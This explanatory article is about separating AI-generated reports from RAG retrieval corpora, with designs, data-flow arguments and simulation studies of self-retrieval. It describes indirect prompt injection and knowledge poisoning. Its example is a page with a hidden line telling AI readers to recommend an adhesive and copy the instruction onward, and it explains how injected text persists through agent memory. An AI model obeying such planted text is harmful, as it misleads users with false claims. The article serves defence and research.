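# Keeping AI-generated outputs out of retrieval corpora: how the separation works, when it fails, and what recycling does

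## How a model's answer can become one of its own sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a collection of documents, called the corpus, and gives the passages it finds to a large language model, which uses them to answer a question. Without retrieval, the model can draw only on what it learned in training. RAG lets it also use whatever the documents contain, such as this morning's price list, a firm's private files or a page from the web. *RAGOps* (Xu, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure that 60 percent of enterprise systems built around language models use some form of RAG.

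Usually, people supply the corpus and the model only reads it. But many systems also save what the model writes, and once that text is searchable, the model can retrieve one answer as evidence for a later one. An output firewall prevents this by keeping generated text from entering the corpus automatically.

### From documents to an answer

A RAG system prepares its store ahead of time and searches it when a question arrives. Preparation starts with collecting documents. The usual methods Xu and colleagues list include web crawlers, programs that poll a database at intervals, and file-system watchers, which detect and collect new files in a folder. The system converts each document to plain text, splits it into passages, and runs each passage through an embedding model, which turns it into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar embeddings. A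 vector store keeps the embeddings along with the text. Splitting, embedding and storing are together called ingestion, and auto-ingestion is ingestion without a person deciding on each document.

When someone asks a question, the system embeds it too, and the vector store returns perhaps ten passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. The system puts these passages, the question, and the developer's standing instructions into the model's context, which is the text the model receives for that request. The model then writes its answer.

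Yao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ControlNet*, express this as one function inside another. With the standing instructions left out and the corpus *C* written in, it comes to

*a* = *f*(*q*, *r*(*q*, *C*); *θ*)

where *q* is the question, *r* the retriever, *f* the model, *θ* the model's weights and *a* the answer. Nothing here carries *a* back to *C*. The loop closes when somebody adds one more step, write-back, which replaces *C* with *C* plus *a*.

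Some designers deliberately add a model's answers to its retrieval corpus. In *Bidirectional RAG*, Chinthala (2025) argues that a conventional corpus cannot grow from what users ask, and proposes storing answers that pass a series of checks. The paper calls the risk of storing false answers "hallucination pollution".

A system can also gain write-back by accident, for example when an assistant saves its reports to a shared folder that a file watcher ingests. Xu and colleagues recommend checking incoming data for quality, completeness, recency, consistency and duplication. These checks don't cover whether the system itself wrote the document. A test for near-duplicates might catch a report that closely paraphrases one source, but probably not one that draws on several.

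Once a model's answer is in the corpus, search can return it like any other passage. It may even be more likely to be returned, since text written to answer a question tends to be close in meaning to that question. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) suggest this might explain why their simulated search returned the model's own pages more often than chance would, though they did not test the explanation.

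### A research assistant and one bad page

Suppose a building firm runs a research assistant that searches the web and the firm's own document store, answers questions from staff, and saves the reports it writes to a shared folder. In March an engineer asks it for a report on adhesives for wall panels. Somebody has planted a false claim on one of the pages it reads, saying that a certain adhesive passed a fire test it had failed. They have also added a line, in type too pale for a visitor to notice, telling any AI system that reads the page to recommend this adhesive and to repeat this instruction in whatever it writes.

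The report repeats the claim about the fire test and cites the page. A file watcher ingests the shared folder, so the report goes into the store. In June a colleague who has never seen the page asks which adhesives have passed the test. The retriever finds the March report, and the assistant replies that an internal report confirms the adhesive passed. This would happen even if the web page had been taken down in April. If the search also finds the original page, the assistant has two documents that agree, but the report only repeats the page's lie.

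The March half of this story is realistic. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) describes attacks on STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, programs that search the web and write long reports from what they find. Co-STORM adds every search snippet to its "knowledge base" without filtering the content, so the planted text got in whenever the search returned the altered page. When attackers altered a single page, the finished report mentioned the planted text in 30.7 percent of cases. The search returned that page only 60.6 percent of the time, which limited how often the attack could succeed. OmniThink, which keeps only the passages closest in meaning to its topic, admitted less of the planted text.

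The pale line of type is an indirect prompt injection. In a direct prompt injection, the user types the text that overrides the developer's instructions. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, showed that an outsider without access to the system can get the same effect by leaving the text where the system will retrieve it. The attack works because the developer's instructions, the user's question and the retrieved passages all reach the model as text in one context, and the model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from content. Greshake and colleagues liken processing untrusted retrieved text to running arbitrary code. One of their targets was Bing's chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Instructions that human visitors could not see on a page still affected the model when it read the page through the browser's sidebar. They also listed copying the injection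 into the assistant's memory as a way for an attacker to make it persist beyond the session.

The false claim is more likely than the instruction to survive summarization. Reports consist of claims, so a competent summary of the page will normally include the one about the fire test. The instruction survives only if its rewritten wording still works as an order.

### What can come back

The loop can do harm even when the page is not malicious. The assistant might misread a table and report that the adhesive holds at 80 degrees when the manufacturer says 60. That error enters the store by the same route. Palanisamy, Chalapathi and colleagues (2026) write in *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that when retrieved evidence is misleading but looks authoritative, the model can make unsupported claims with more confidence than it would have had without retrieval. Greshake and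 colleagues mention an early incident, with no attacker involved, in which search chatbots cited one another's misinformation.

Recycling can also do damage by making a model's answers less varied, even if none of them contains a false sentence. Druck and Smith asked a model ten times to name the best streamers on Twitch, a live-video site. Using the same web pages each time, it gave ten lists that overlapped but differed. They then had the model turn one of its answers into an article, which they call a self-authored reference, replaced one of the source web pages with it, and repeated the process. After a few rounds, all ten answers named exactly the same people. One streamer who had appeared in many of the early lists was gone, and another had gone from half of the lists to all of them.

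A die can illustrate this kind of drift. If you roll a fair die ten times, there is about a one in six chance that you never get a two. If that happens and you reweight the die to match those rolls, it will never show a two again.

Accuracy checks can miss the narrowing. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, added polished AI-written articles to a pool of web documents until the articles filled about four fifths of the top search results. Answer accuracy stayed around 70 percent throughout.

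Planted content differs from accidental errors because an attacker picks the question to corrupt and words the text so that a search for that question will find it. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses the term knowledge poisoning for putting malicious content into a corpus, a file or an agent's memory before retrieval, where it can persist across queries and sessions. Palanisamy and colleagues add that the content remains there until someone detects and removes it.

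These differences affect which defence works. A fact-checker may catch the wrong temperature, and a scanner that looks for commands may catch the line of pale text. Neither has reason to flag a list of adhesives that is accurate but too short.

### Where it can come back from

So far the report has come back through the vector store, which serves all users but returns a passage only when it is similar to the question. An answer can also come back through agent memory, the notes that an AI agent keeps between sessions. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes early systems as stateless, with each turn starting afresh, and later ones as keeping dialogue, search history and even the model's own generated thoughts beyond a single query. In the example, the assistant might note that the firm favours the adhesive, and later sessions would then begin with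 that note in its context, before the user asks anything.

*Utility Under Attack* (2026) describes how memory changes an attack. An application without memory discards the context after each request, so the attack ends there. If an agent has memory, planted text that does nothing on arrival can still work later, as long as the agent stores and retrieves it. The defender can act when the agent writes the note and again at re-entry, when the note enters a model's context again.

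Text can re-enter a model's input without being returned by a search. *MemoryDojo* (2026) tracks an email instruction that an attacker planted in the first session of an agent running on Letta, a framework for agents with long-term memory. The instruction was still in the first item of the agent's memory input before session 20, because Letta always includes that part of the memory. In Memora, another memory system, the search did not return the poisoned episode, but it did return a harmless fact linked to that episode, and the system followed the link.

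The firm might also publish the March report. Search engines then index it, and the assistant's next web search can return it even if the firm keeps it out of its own store. Other firms' assistants can find it too. The answer can also come back in a person's words. Druck and Smith point out that a writer who takes a list from a chatbot and writes the article by hand passes on the model's answer in a form that no detector of AI text would flag.

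### Firewalls that inspect text

Some products and prototypes called "RAG firewalls" do a different job from an output firewall. ControlNet, built by Yao and colleagues, checks the model's activations, the internal values it computes while processing a query or a document, for shifts away from the pattern that legitimate text produces. When it finds one, it steers the model away from the harmful answer. Yao and colleagues report a detection score (AUROC) above 0.909, which means that ControlNet rates a randomly chosen malicious item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 90% of the time.

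*ElephantBroker* (2026), a runtime system for AI agents, scans tool outputs at ingestion and extracts no facts from any output it flags as an injection or as adversarial. The "output rails" that Xu and colleagues describe check an answer on its way to the user and can reject or edit it there. They do not control whether the answer also goes into the store.

All of these tools judge text, so they can judge wrongly. A scanner has little reason to flag the claim about the fire test, which is worded like any other product information. An output firewall saves all findings as files, sound or poisoned, without judging their content, and provides no automatic step to index them. This keeps the firm's good reports out of the store too. It also doesn't help the engineer in March, because the bad page came in from the web. A firm could reasonably both screen what comes in and separate what goes out.

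### Retrieval and model collapse

Discussions of recycled AI text often use the term "model collapse", which describes a problem in training. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, defined it as a degenerative process in which the output of one generation of models pollutes the training data of the next. They attribute it mainly to sampling, since any finite sample loses some rare events. The problem can get worse if a model is too simple to represent the true distribution, or if its training procedure settles on a poor fit even with unlimited data. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued through nine generations. Performance on real text got worse, though only slightly when each generation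 also trained on a tenth of the original data. They call the resulting defects irreversible.

Researchers disagree about how far this applies to the models that companies train. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, report a general view that a collapsed model can hardly recover, along with evidence that accumulating real data in the training set mitigates the problem. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of "model collapse" across 28 papers. They argue that many prominent studies unrealistically discard all earlier data after each round, and conclude that developers can readily avoid several of the best-known collapse scenarios. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) likewise finds that collapse is not inevitable when models learn from synthetic data and depends on contamination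 from unstable sources.

Recycling through retrieval changes only *C* in the formula, whereas training on generated text changes *θ*. If the firm later removes the generated documents, the same model therefore answers the same question from the same evidence as before. A control run by Druck and Smith is consistent with this. With no self-authored references among the sources, the answers showed only the ordinary variation of random sampling. This is limited evidence, because the sources never contained such pages and the run therefore did not test the effect of removing them.

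Retrieval is also the faster of the two routes. Training a new model takes a long time, and generated text is only part of its training data. A stored report can influence the next answer, which may draw on only ten passages. Druck and Smith therefore suggest that retrieval could narrow answers more dramatically than retraining.

Cleaning the store depends on records. Xu and colleagues advise operators to archive old versions and log every change, so that they can restore the data to an earlier state. If the building firm went back to February, it would lose every legitimate document it has added since. To remove only the affected documents, it has to know that the June answer came from the March report and the March report from the web page. It also has to search the notes in agent memory separately. The firm no longer controls a report it has published, and if a crawler collects that report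 for a future model's training set, the false fire test may end up in the model's weights too.

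## Keeping findings out of the index: design and guarantee

The building firm can break the loop and still keep its assistant's reports. The assistant still searches the web and the firm's store and saves its reports for staff to read, but it now saves them in a place that the indexer, the program that carries out ingestion, never reads. A few other parts of the design maintain this separation and allow good findings to be added to the index.

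### The parts of the design

The indexer reads only the source folder. Naming that folder in the indexer's settings is safer than letting it read the whole drive with listed exceptions, because any folder created later is then excluded by default. People decide what goes into the source folder, and their rules can be strict. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a planned help system at the particle-physics laboratory CERN that accepts only sources already in the experiment's official tools. Experts give each new document a type, tags and a period of validity, and they retire it or mark it obsolete when a newer procedure replaces it. The system builds its index from versioned snapshots, so every passage it retrieves carries a document identifier, a version and a timestamp.

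The assistant writes its reports to a separate output folder, which has to sit beside the source folder because an indexer that reads a folder will usually read its subfolders too. */research (L2)*, a small published command for coding agents, handles the writing half of this by saving each investigation as a dated text file in a dedicated folder. Findings can also be stored in other forms. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats files as an implementation choice and notes that an object store or a database of execution traces may keep records more reliably. In any form, the findings must be out of the indexer's reach. A separate folder gives no protection if the storage product indexes everything in it, a feature some vendors advertise. According to Fastio's *How to Manage AI Research Agent Storage*, a guide to the company's own product, a workspace with the indexing feature turned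 on indexes all files automatically, including research that an agent has just saved.

The permissions have to match the layout. The assistant's search tool connects to the vector store through a read-only account, and only the indexer's account can write to it. The assistant must also be unable to write to the source folder, because the indexer would add any file saved there to the store. Telling the model not to write to these places isn't enough. Agno's *Grounding research*, a guide to building research agents, advises developers to put hard policy in code or tool permissions, since instructions only guide a model.

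Several systems already enforce this kind of limit for other reasons. The memory system in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) mounts its corpus read-only. An evaluation component in *Smart Content Ingestion for Generative AI Workloads* (2026) opens the vector index with a read-only flag, so it cannot alter the index it is grading. Elastic, the search company, gives the sub-agents of a research pipeline different permissions. The one that gathers findings cannot query them, and the ones that evaluate findings cannot add any.

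Each report cites the original sources it drew on, even when the assistant learned of a source from an earlier report. *Provenance Debt in AI Knowledge Bases*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, recommends attaching the time of generation, the model version, the retrieved documents' IDs and a flag that marks the text as synthetic. These records block nothing by themselves, but they let a reader check the claim about the fire test against the page, and let the firm look up which reports used the page once someone finds that it is bad.

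The firm will want some reports in the store, so a person can promote one. *When AI summaries become your sources*, another practitioner's post, recommends treating model output as a draft until someone has read and corrected it and is willing to answer for it. At the building firm, an engineer would open the cited page, ask the manufacturer for the test certificate, and only then copy the report into the source folder under her own name. If the report is useful mainly because it turned up a document, she can promote that document instead. An automatic check could be faster, but the design would no longer be a firewall if a program decided which text entered the store.

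Finally, a test shows whether the separation holds in the running system. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list canary tests among the defences for model training in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). There, developers plant a unique string in the data and check whether the model reproduces it. The firm can do something similar with its store:

1. Save a report in the output folder that contains a random string and an invented fact, say the curing time of an adhesive that does not exist.
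2. Save a different string and a different invented fact in the source folder.
3. Wait until the indexer has run.
4. Look for both strings in the stored text, and ask the assistant about both facts.

The search should find the second pair but never the first. Without the second pair, a broken search would pass the test. The exact-text lookup matters because a search by meaning may miss a random string that is in the index. The firm should repeat the test after any change to its file syncing or indexer settings.

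### Why planted text cannot multiply

The system can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow wherever text moves without a person deciding to move it. Arrows run from the source folder to the store, from the store and the web to the model, and from the model to the output folder, where staff read the reports. Auto-ingestion adds an arrow from the output folder to the store, which creates a loop. Planted text can go around this loop any number of times, adding another copy to the store each time. Without auto-ingestion, planted text can still travel from the store to the staff, but it cannot return to the store automatically.

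Counting makes the claim exact. Call a document tainted if it is the planted page, or if it repeats the page's claim because a model read it there or in another tainted document. Let *T* be the number of tainted documents in the store. From one day to the next,

*T*(tomorrow) = *T*(today) + *s* + *p* + *g* − *r*

where *s* counts tainted documents that arrive from outside through the source folder, *p* counts tainted reports that a person promotes by mistake, *g* counts tainted answers that the system ingests by itself, and *r* counts tainted documents that somebody removes. The firewall sets *g* to zero. After that, *T* no longer depends on how many questions staff ask or how often the answers repeat the claim. One planted page remains one tainted document until an outsider gets another one in or a person promotes a bad report.

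The argument assumes nothing about the model, so it holds however easily the model is fooled. This fits the advice in *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a systematization of attacks on AI agents, that operators should assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. *SoK* represents attacks as graphs, in which a defence blocks one of the edges between an attacker's foothold and the damage. It also counts the indexing pipeline and the stores for private corpora as part of the trusted computing base, the components whose compromise undermines the security of the whole system.

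Auto-ingestion lets an attacker without write access add false claims to the corpus. Dehghantanha says that poisoning an index typically requires access to change the corpus. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang likewise distinguish attackers who can write to a RAG corpus from those who only control a web page or email that the system may read. With auto-ingestion, the second kind of attacker can also change the corpus. The person who planted the false fire test has no account at the building firm, yet the assistant copies the claim into the firm's store.

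Computer security researchers call the strong form of this property noninterference, meaning that what happens on one side of a boundary doesn't affect what an observer sees on the other. Here it means that, between promotions, the store would hold the same documents whatever the model had written. The firm can check this by rebuilding the index from the source folder and comparing the result with the live store. Any document that appears only in the live store either came in by another route or was removed from the folder but not from the index.

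The argument's weak point is that it fails if the designer leaves an arrow out of the drawing. A model can also read saved findings without any search. *Bad Memory* (2026) describes workspace files that agents load automatically when a session starts. The agent in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026) keeps its memory in ordinary files and lists them before it writes each response. In such systems, the model can keep reading its own text even when the corpus is clean.

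### A worked example

The following numbers are hypothetical. The firm's store holds 1,000 documents. One of them is the planted page about the adhesive, which an employee saved there in good faith. The assistant retrieves five passages for each question, staff ask 20 questions a day about adhesives, and half the answers repeat the false claim.

With auto-ingestion, ten tainted answers enter the store every day. After one day, 11 tainted documents are candidates for the five places in each search. By day 30 there are 301, and the store has grown to 1,600 documents. If the firm then discovers the original page and deletes it, 300 remain. With the firewall, the store holds one tainted document throughout, and deleting it leaves none.

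| Tainted documents in the store | Auto-ingestion | Output firewall |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 |
| After day 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Day 30, before the deletion | 301 | 1 |
| Day 30, after the deletion | 300 | 0 |
| Day 60, if half the answers still repeat the claim | 600 | 0 |

The number of tainted documents matters because each search returns only five passages. If the planted page is short enough to form a single passage, at least four of the five come from elsewhere, and some may contradict it. From the first day of auto-ingestion, tainted documents can fill all five places. By day 30 the store holds 600 answers about adhesives, 300 of them tainted. If a search picked five of those answers at random, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that none of them contained the claim.

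The crudest assumption here is that the share stays at one half. It would probably rise as tainted passages made up more of each search's results, and it could fall if the store held a clear refutation. Neither change affects the firewall column. A duplicate filter would slow the growth in the other column, though answers to 20 differently worded questions may not look like duplicates.

The two designs differ most in labour when a document has to be deleted. Under auto-ingestion, the firm has to find 300 documents written in its own house style, some of which cite only earlier answers. Few organizations record which documents a model used to write each new one, so tianpan.co expects most to rebuild the affected part of the corpus from primary sources. With the firewall, the firm removes one document from the source folder and the index.

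### Integrity levels and taint

Kenneth Biba set out the best-known rules for this kind of flow in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). His model gives every program and piece of data an integrity level, which is how far people can rely on it. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) applies two of the rules to AI agents. A program may not read data below its own level unless it drops to that level, and it may not write to anything above its level. So when a model reads untrusted text, its level falls, and it may no longer authorize an action that requires a high level.

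*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) turns the falling level into a policy that programmers can use. Whenever a model reads untrusted data, its privileges drop to those of the data's source. In the case of the March report, the owner of the adhesive page has no right to add documents to the firm's store, so under this policy the assistant has no such right either after reading the page.

An output firewall produces this result without integrity levels, by treating every answer as if the model had just read something untrustworthy. This is cruder than Biba's rules, which would allow a report that draws only on the firm's own test certificates into the store. The firewall keeps that report out until someone promotes it.

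In one respect, though, the firewall is stricter than Biba's rules, which stop text from moving up a level but permit writing at the writer's own level. In the worked example, the planted page is already in the store. If the firm gives the whole store the level of its least reliable document, the assistant can read the page and write 300 answers back without breaking a rule. If each document has its own level, the answers inherit the page's low level but still accumulate in the store, and the rules protect only a reader that refuses low-level documents.

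Taint tracking is the finer-grained alternative. The system marks data from an untrusted source, keeps the mark as the data moves, and blocks marked data from sensitive destinations, which could include the indexer. *RTBAS* (2025), a defence for agents that call tools, uses four labels combining trusted or untrusted with public or private, and lets information flow only to a category at least as restrictive as the one it came from. Text from the adhesive page would therefore remain untrusted after the assistant rewrote it.

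The difficulty is carrying the mark through a language model. Ordinary taint tracking follows values through a program's memory, but a model reads its whole context at once and writes new sentences. Cai and Wen (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, argue that the tracker must also follow rewording, influence on decisions, and persistence through memory from one session to the next. Influence is the hardest to see. If the page persuades the assistant to leave a rival adhesive out of its report, the page has shaped a report that contains none of the page's words. Cai and Wen report that NeuroTaint, their tracker for such cases, traced flows from source to destination substantially better than FIDES, an earlier system that attaches labels to data, across 400 scenarios from 20 agent frameworks.

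Even a better tracker gives a guarantee that "holds only where the tracking reaches" (*The LLMbda Calculus*, 2026), and tracking rarely covers everything. The marks also have to persist after the session ends. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) requires this for sensitive data such as credentials, and a tracker also needs it to connect the March report with the June question.

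Taint tracking also misses some errors that the firewall catches. If the assistant misreads a table in a trusted document and writes 80 degrees instead of 60, the report carries no mark because every input was trusted, and the indexer accepts it. A designer could fix this by labelling the model itself as an untrusted source. Every answer would then carry the mark and the indexer would refuse it, so the tracker would work as an output firewall.

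### Published designs and the missing comparison

*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) describes the closest published design, a question-answering system that O'Hare runs on a knowledge base of about 8,100 pages. A pipeline extracts factual statements from podcast transcripts and at first also inserted them into the existing pages. O'Hare tested the insertion step on copies of the pages, using statements from ten model configurations. A model judged each page before and after insertion on a scale from −2 to 2, without knowing which version was which. The average was negative for all ten configurations, between −0.44 and −1.04, and O'Hare switched the step off.

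In the redesign, statements first go on "ledger" pages, one for each episode, which readers can see but the question-answering system does not use. A statement enters the text that the system serves only after it passes two automatic checks and a person approves it in a queue of proposals. The ledger pages correspond to the output folder and the approval to the promotion step, with automatic checks added before the human one. O'Hare presents this as an architecture and reports no measurements of it.

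The test behind the redesign is also narrow. It used ten episodes of one podcast and models as judges, and it could not establish whether the pages got worse because the insertions were false or because small facts diluted good prose. The ledger controls how new text enters the corpus, regardless of who wrote it, so the design does not keep AI-written text out. Language models wrote almost all of the served pages under O'Hare's direction, the automatic gates check consistency, not truth, and O'Hare documents no systematic human review.

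Other designs protect the original sources but still let the model reuse its own output. *LLM Wiki*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy (2026), describes a folder of raw sources that the model reads but never changes, and a second folder of pages that the model writes. The model answers questions from the second folder, and good answers are saved there as new pages, so a user's explorations accumulate. One commenter asked how to keep hallucinations from becoming accepted as true over many rounds of updating. Read-only sources do not prevent this, because the model mostly reads its own pages, but they make it possible to delete those pages and start again.

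*DRFLOW* (2026), a benchmark for research agents, puts the agent's own intermediate findings into the vector store with the documents it retrieves. The final stage of a long task can then combine evidence that the agent found many steps apart. Each session has a separate store, so an error can circulate within one task but does not pass through the store to the next. A firm could allow this kind of store within a run and put the firewall between runs.

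No published experiment seems to have run the same assistant twice, once with findings kept in files and once with auto-ingestion, and compared the answers. Chinthala addresses a related question but objects that read-only systems throw away useful answers. The case for the firewall therefore rests on the data-flow argument, which shows that a correctly wired store accumulates no tainted documents through the assistant's own answers. It doesn't show how many wrong answers the firewall prevents in practice, or how much staff lose when a search cannot find last month's good report. An experiment could measure both by giving two copies of one system the same questions and the same planted page, deleting the page halfway, and scoring the answers before and after.

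### What the firewall does not stop

Keeping outputs in a separate folder doesn't stop a planted page from working the first time the assistant reads it on the web or retrieves it from the store. If planting pages is easy, an attacker also doesn't need the assistant's outputs to be recycled. *SoK* (2026), another systematization of knowledge, this one on agentic RAG, cites a study in which as few as five crafted documents made systems give the attacker's answer 90 percent of the time. The firewall would keep the number of tainted documents at five, but that is enough to fill every place in the firm's search results.

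The assistant can also keep retrieving the original page for as long as it is in the store. In the worked example, it can retrieve the page for each of the 20 daily questions, and by day 30 it has written 300 reports that repeat the claim, as many as under auto-ingestion. The firewall keeps those reports out of the index and shortens the clean-up once someone finds the page. Finding the page takes other means, such as a complaint, an audit or a scanner.

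The firewall has no effect within a single run. An agent that searches in several steps can meet planted text at each one, according to the systematization of agentic RAG, and injected instructions can change its plan or make it call tools it should not or send data out. All of this can happen before the agent writes a report. Limits on what the agent may do while it works are a separate defence.

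A reader who believes the report may also act on it. *TriFleetRCA* (2026) studies an assistant that diagnoses faults in computer clusters using runbooks, the written procedures that engineers follow when something breaks. The assistant has no permission to execute anything, but an attacker who edits a runbook can still get a destructive command into its advice, and an on-call engineer may run it. At the building firm, somebody may have ordered the adhesive by day 30, or copied the claim into a specification and filed it in the source folder as their own work. Deleting the page does not inform these people, so the firm has to look up the reports that cite it and tell whoever read them.

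## Simulations of systems that retrieve their own output

Several research groups have simulated retrieval without a firewall. They add model-written documents to a store, have a model answer questions from it, and in most cases repeat the cycle many times. Their results bear on whether the accumulated documents do harm, which the data-flow argument leaves open. A search might not return them, or might return them without making the answers worse.

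### Errors that settle in

Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spiral of Silence*, ran the cycle for ten rounds with models that are now several generations old, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama 2. They took 200 questions from each of four public question sets and started with a store of human-written documents. Five models each wrote a 100-word background document on every question from memory, and these went into the store. In each later round, the system searched the store, gave each model the top five documents, and added the new background document that the model wrote. Each round added 4,000 documents, five per question. Chen and colleagues deleted phrases such as "As an AI language model", which would have revealed where the text came from.

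At first the new documents helped. One of the search methods, BM25, ranks documents by the words they share with the question and gives rare words more weight. With BM25, the share of TriviaQA questions for which at least one of the top five documents contained the correct answer rose from 62.5 to 82 percent. After that, search got worse. Between the first and last rounds, the same measure fell by an average of 21.4 percent on the NQ question set and 19.4 percent on PopQA. Yet the models answered about as many questions correctly at the end as at the beginning.

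Splitting the questions by whether the models answered them correctly explains both results. When the models were right, each round added documents containing the right answer, until all five search results had it. This didn't raise the search score, because one correct document is enough to count. When the models were wrong, each round added documents with wrong answers, until the last human-written document with the right answer dropped out of the top five. This lowered the search score but not the accuracy of the answers, which were already wrong. By the tenth round, the search results for a question tended to be either all right or all wrong, and fewer than 1 percent of questions changed from right to wrong or back in a round.

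A firm that tracked only its assistant's average accuracy would not notice this. For example, the March report might have given an adhesive's temperature limit as 80 degrees instead of 60. If the firm's system behaved like the simulation, the June answer would be no more wrong than the March one, but the manufacturer's data sheet would no longer appear in the search results. The contradiction would then be missing from both the model's input and the sources a colleague would check.

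Chen and colleagues also report that human-written documents fell below 10 percent of the top 50 results on all four question sets. Much of this drop follows from the set-up, because by the tenth round the store held 50 generated documents written to answer each question, enough to fill all 50 places. The first round is more informative, because each question then had only five generated documents competing with the whole human collection. BM25 gave the generated documents between 20 and 58 percent of the top five places, depending on the question set. BGE, a search model that compares embeddings, gave them between 81 and 86 percent.

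Better models did not prevent the shift. In a separate run with BM25, Chen and colleagues started with a half-billion-parameter model and moved to larger ones over the rounds, ending with GPT-3.5-Turbo and other models from the same period. Accuracy on NQ rose from 29.5 to 33.7 percent, but human documents fell from 77.7 to 5.8 percent of the top five results, and the share of questions with a correct document in the top 20 dropped from 68.5 to 47.5 percent. At the end, text by the half-billion-parameter model, the weakest, still held 12.5 percent of the top places, compared with 0.9 percent for a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. If nobody removes them, bad early documents can keep being retrieved after better models replace the one that wrote them.

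In another run, the five models wrote documents supporting the same false answer to each question, and these replaced the initial background documents. The system then gave the false answer more often than the correct one on NQ and PopQA. Correct answers became slightly more common as the rounds continued, but the false answers persisted to the end. The planted documents made claims but gave no instructions, so this run did not test whether planted instructions survive the cycle.

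Chen and colleagues tried two filters on the search results. With a detector of AI-written text, human documents still made up more than 30 percent of the top five results on NQ after ten rounds, but the models' accuracy on TriviaQA fell by more than 14 percent. They suspect that the detector also removed valid human documents. A filter that replaced near-duplicates with the next document kept accuracy steady or improved it, but did little to keep human documents in the results. The human share continued to fall under both filters.

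### Polished articles in a pool of web pages

Yu and colleagues found that accuracy stayed stable as AI-written articles took over the search results, but for a different reason. They drew 1,000 questions from MS MARCO, a large public set of search queries with human-checked answers, and collected ten web pages for each question through Google. GPT-5-nano, a small and cheap model, then wrote 20 articles per question, each combining a random selection of the ten pages. They prompted it to act as a specialist in search-engine optimization, or getting pages ranked highly, and to work in distinctive keywords from the original pages. In each of 20 rounds, they added one article per question to the pool. They ranked the pool with BM25 and with a second method in which GPT-5-nano reorders the results by meaning.

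| AI-written share of the pool | Share of top ten, BM25 | Answer accuracy, BM25 | Share of top ten, model ranker | Answer accuracy, model ranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% | 0% | 68.4% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 69.5% | 45.1% | 70.2% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 69.1% | 76.0% | 70.9% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 67.7% | 80.0% | 70.2% |

In every round shown, the generated share of the top ten was well above the generated share of the pool, which it would have matched if the ranking had been random. The models cited generated articles at a still higher rate than search returned them. Yu and colleagues write that the model ranker favored generated articles more strongly than BM25 did in every round, but their figures show the two about level by the last round.

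Accuracy held because the generated articles were correct more often than the original web pages. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, compared every document with the reference answer and judged 66.8 percent of the articles correct, against 51.7 percent of the pages. An article that combines several pages has more chances to include the right answer. The articles drew only on the original pages, and the system's answers never went back into the pool, so errors could not build up from round to round. The experiment therefore shows what happens when generated text floods a search, but it does not test recycling.

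Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment with hostile documents. GPT-5-nano wrote a clickbait article on each question without seeing the web pages, and a second step replaced names and numbers with plausible wrong ones. The judge found 38.4 percent of these documents correct. With BM25, they made up 14 percent of the top ten when they were a third of the pool, 24 percent when they were half, and 19 percent when they were two thirds. With the model ranker, they stayed below 0.1 percent of the top ten at every level. The answering model hardly ever cited them, and accuracy with BM25 fell only from 68.2 to 65.6 percent.

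The model used as ranker may have pushed the hostile articles down because they were less relevant, not because they were false. The polished articles drew on the original pages and used their keywords, while the hostile ones were clickbait that did neither. The result may therefore be less encouraging than it looks for systems that can use a model as ranker. The experiment gives little reason to think a ranker would push down the building firm's planted page, which is an ordinary product page with one false sentence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated generic optimization, not the work of an expert attacker.

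### Answers that become identical

Druck and Smith measured how similar the answers were to one another, not whether they were correct. They used 1,019 questions of two kinds. Entity questions ask for a comparison of named things, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Editorial questions are open-ended, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Druck and Smith left out factual questions with a single right answer, because ten answers to such a question should agree.

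Every round followed the pattern of the Twitch example: the model answered the question ten times, then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, with instructions not to change the substance. The three designs differ in how these self-authored articles come back:

- In Replace All, articles written from the latest answers take the place of every source in the next round. This ran for 10 rounds.
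- In Replace One, a single article replaces one original source per round, so the originals run out by round 10. This ran for 20 rounds.
- In Search, nothing leaves the pool. Each round adds one article to it, and a vector store returns the ten passages that best match the question. This ran for 30 rounds.

Of the three, Search most resembles the building firm's store, where the legitimate documents stay and the reports compete with them for retrieval. Replace All and Replace One assume that the system always retrieves the new articles.

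An entity question counted as collapsed when all ten answers named exactly the same things. An editorial question counted as collapsed when GPT-5.2 classified all ten pairs of answers it compared as paraphrases. By these definitions, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6 percent) ended in collapse. Based on the starting rates Druck and Smith give, about 8 percent met the definition before any self-authored article entered.

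| Design | Model | Entity questions collapsed, start → end | Editorial questions collapsed, start → end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 30% → 91% |
| Replace One | GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% → 88% | 21% → 95% |
| Search | GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% → 77% | 32% → 75% |
| Search, larger run | GPT-5.2 | 7% → 74% | 8% → 83% |
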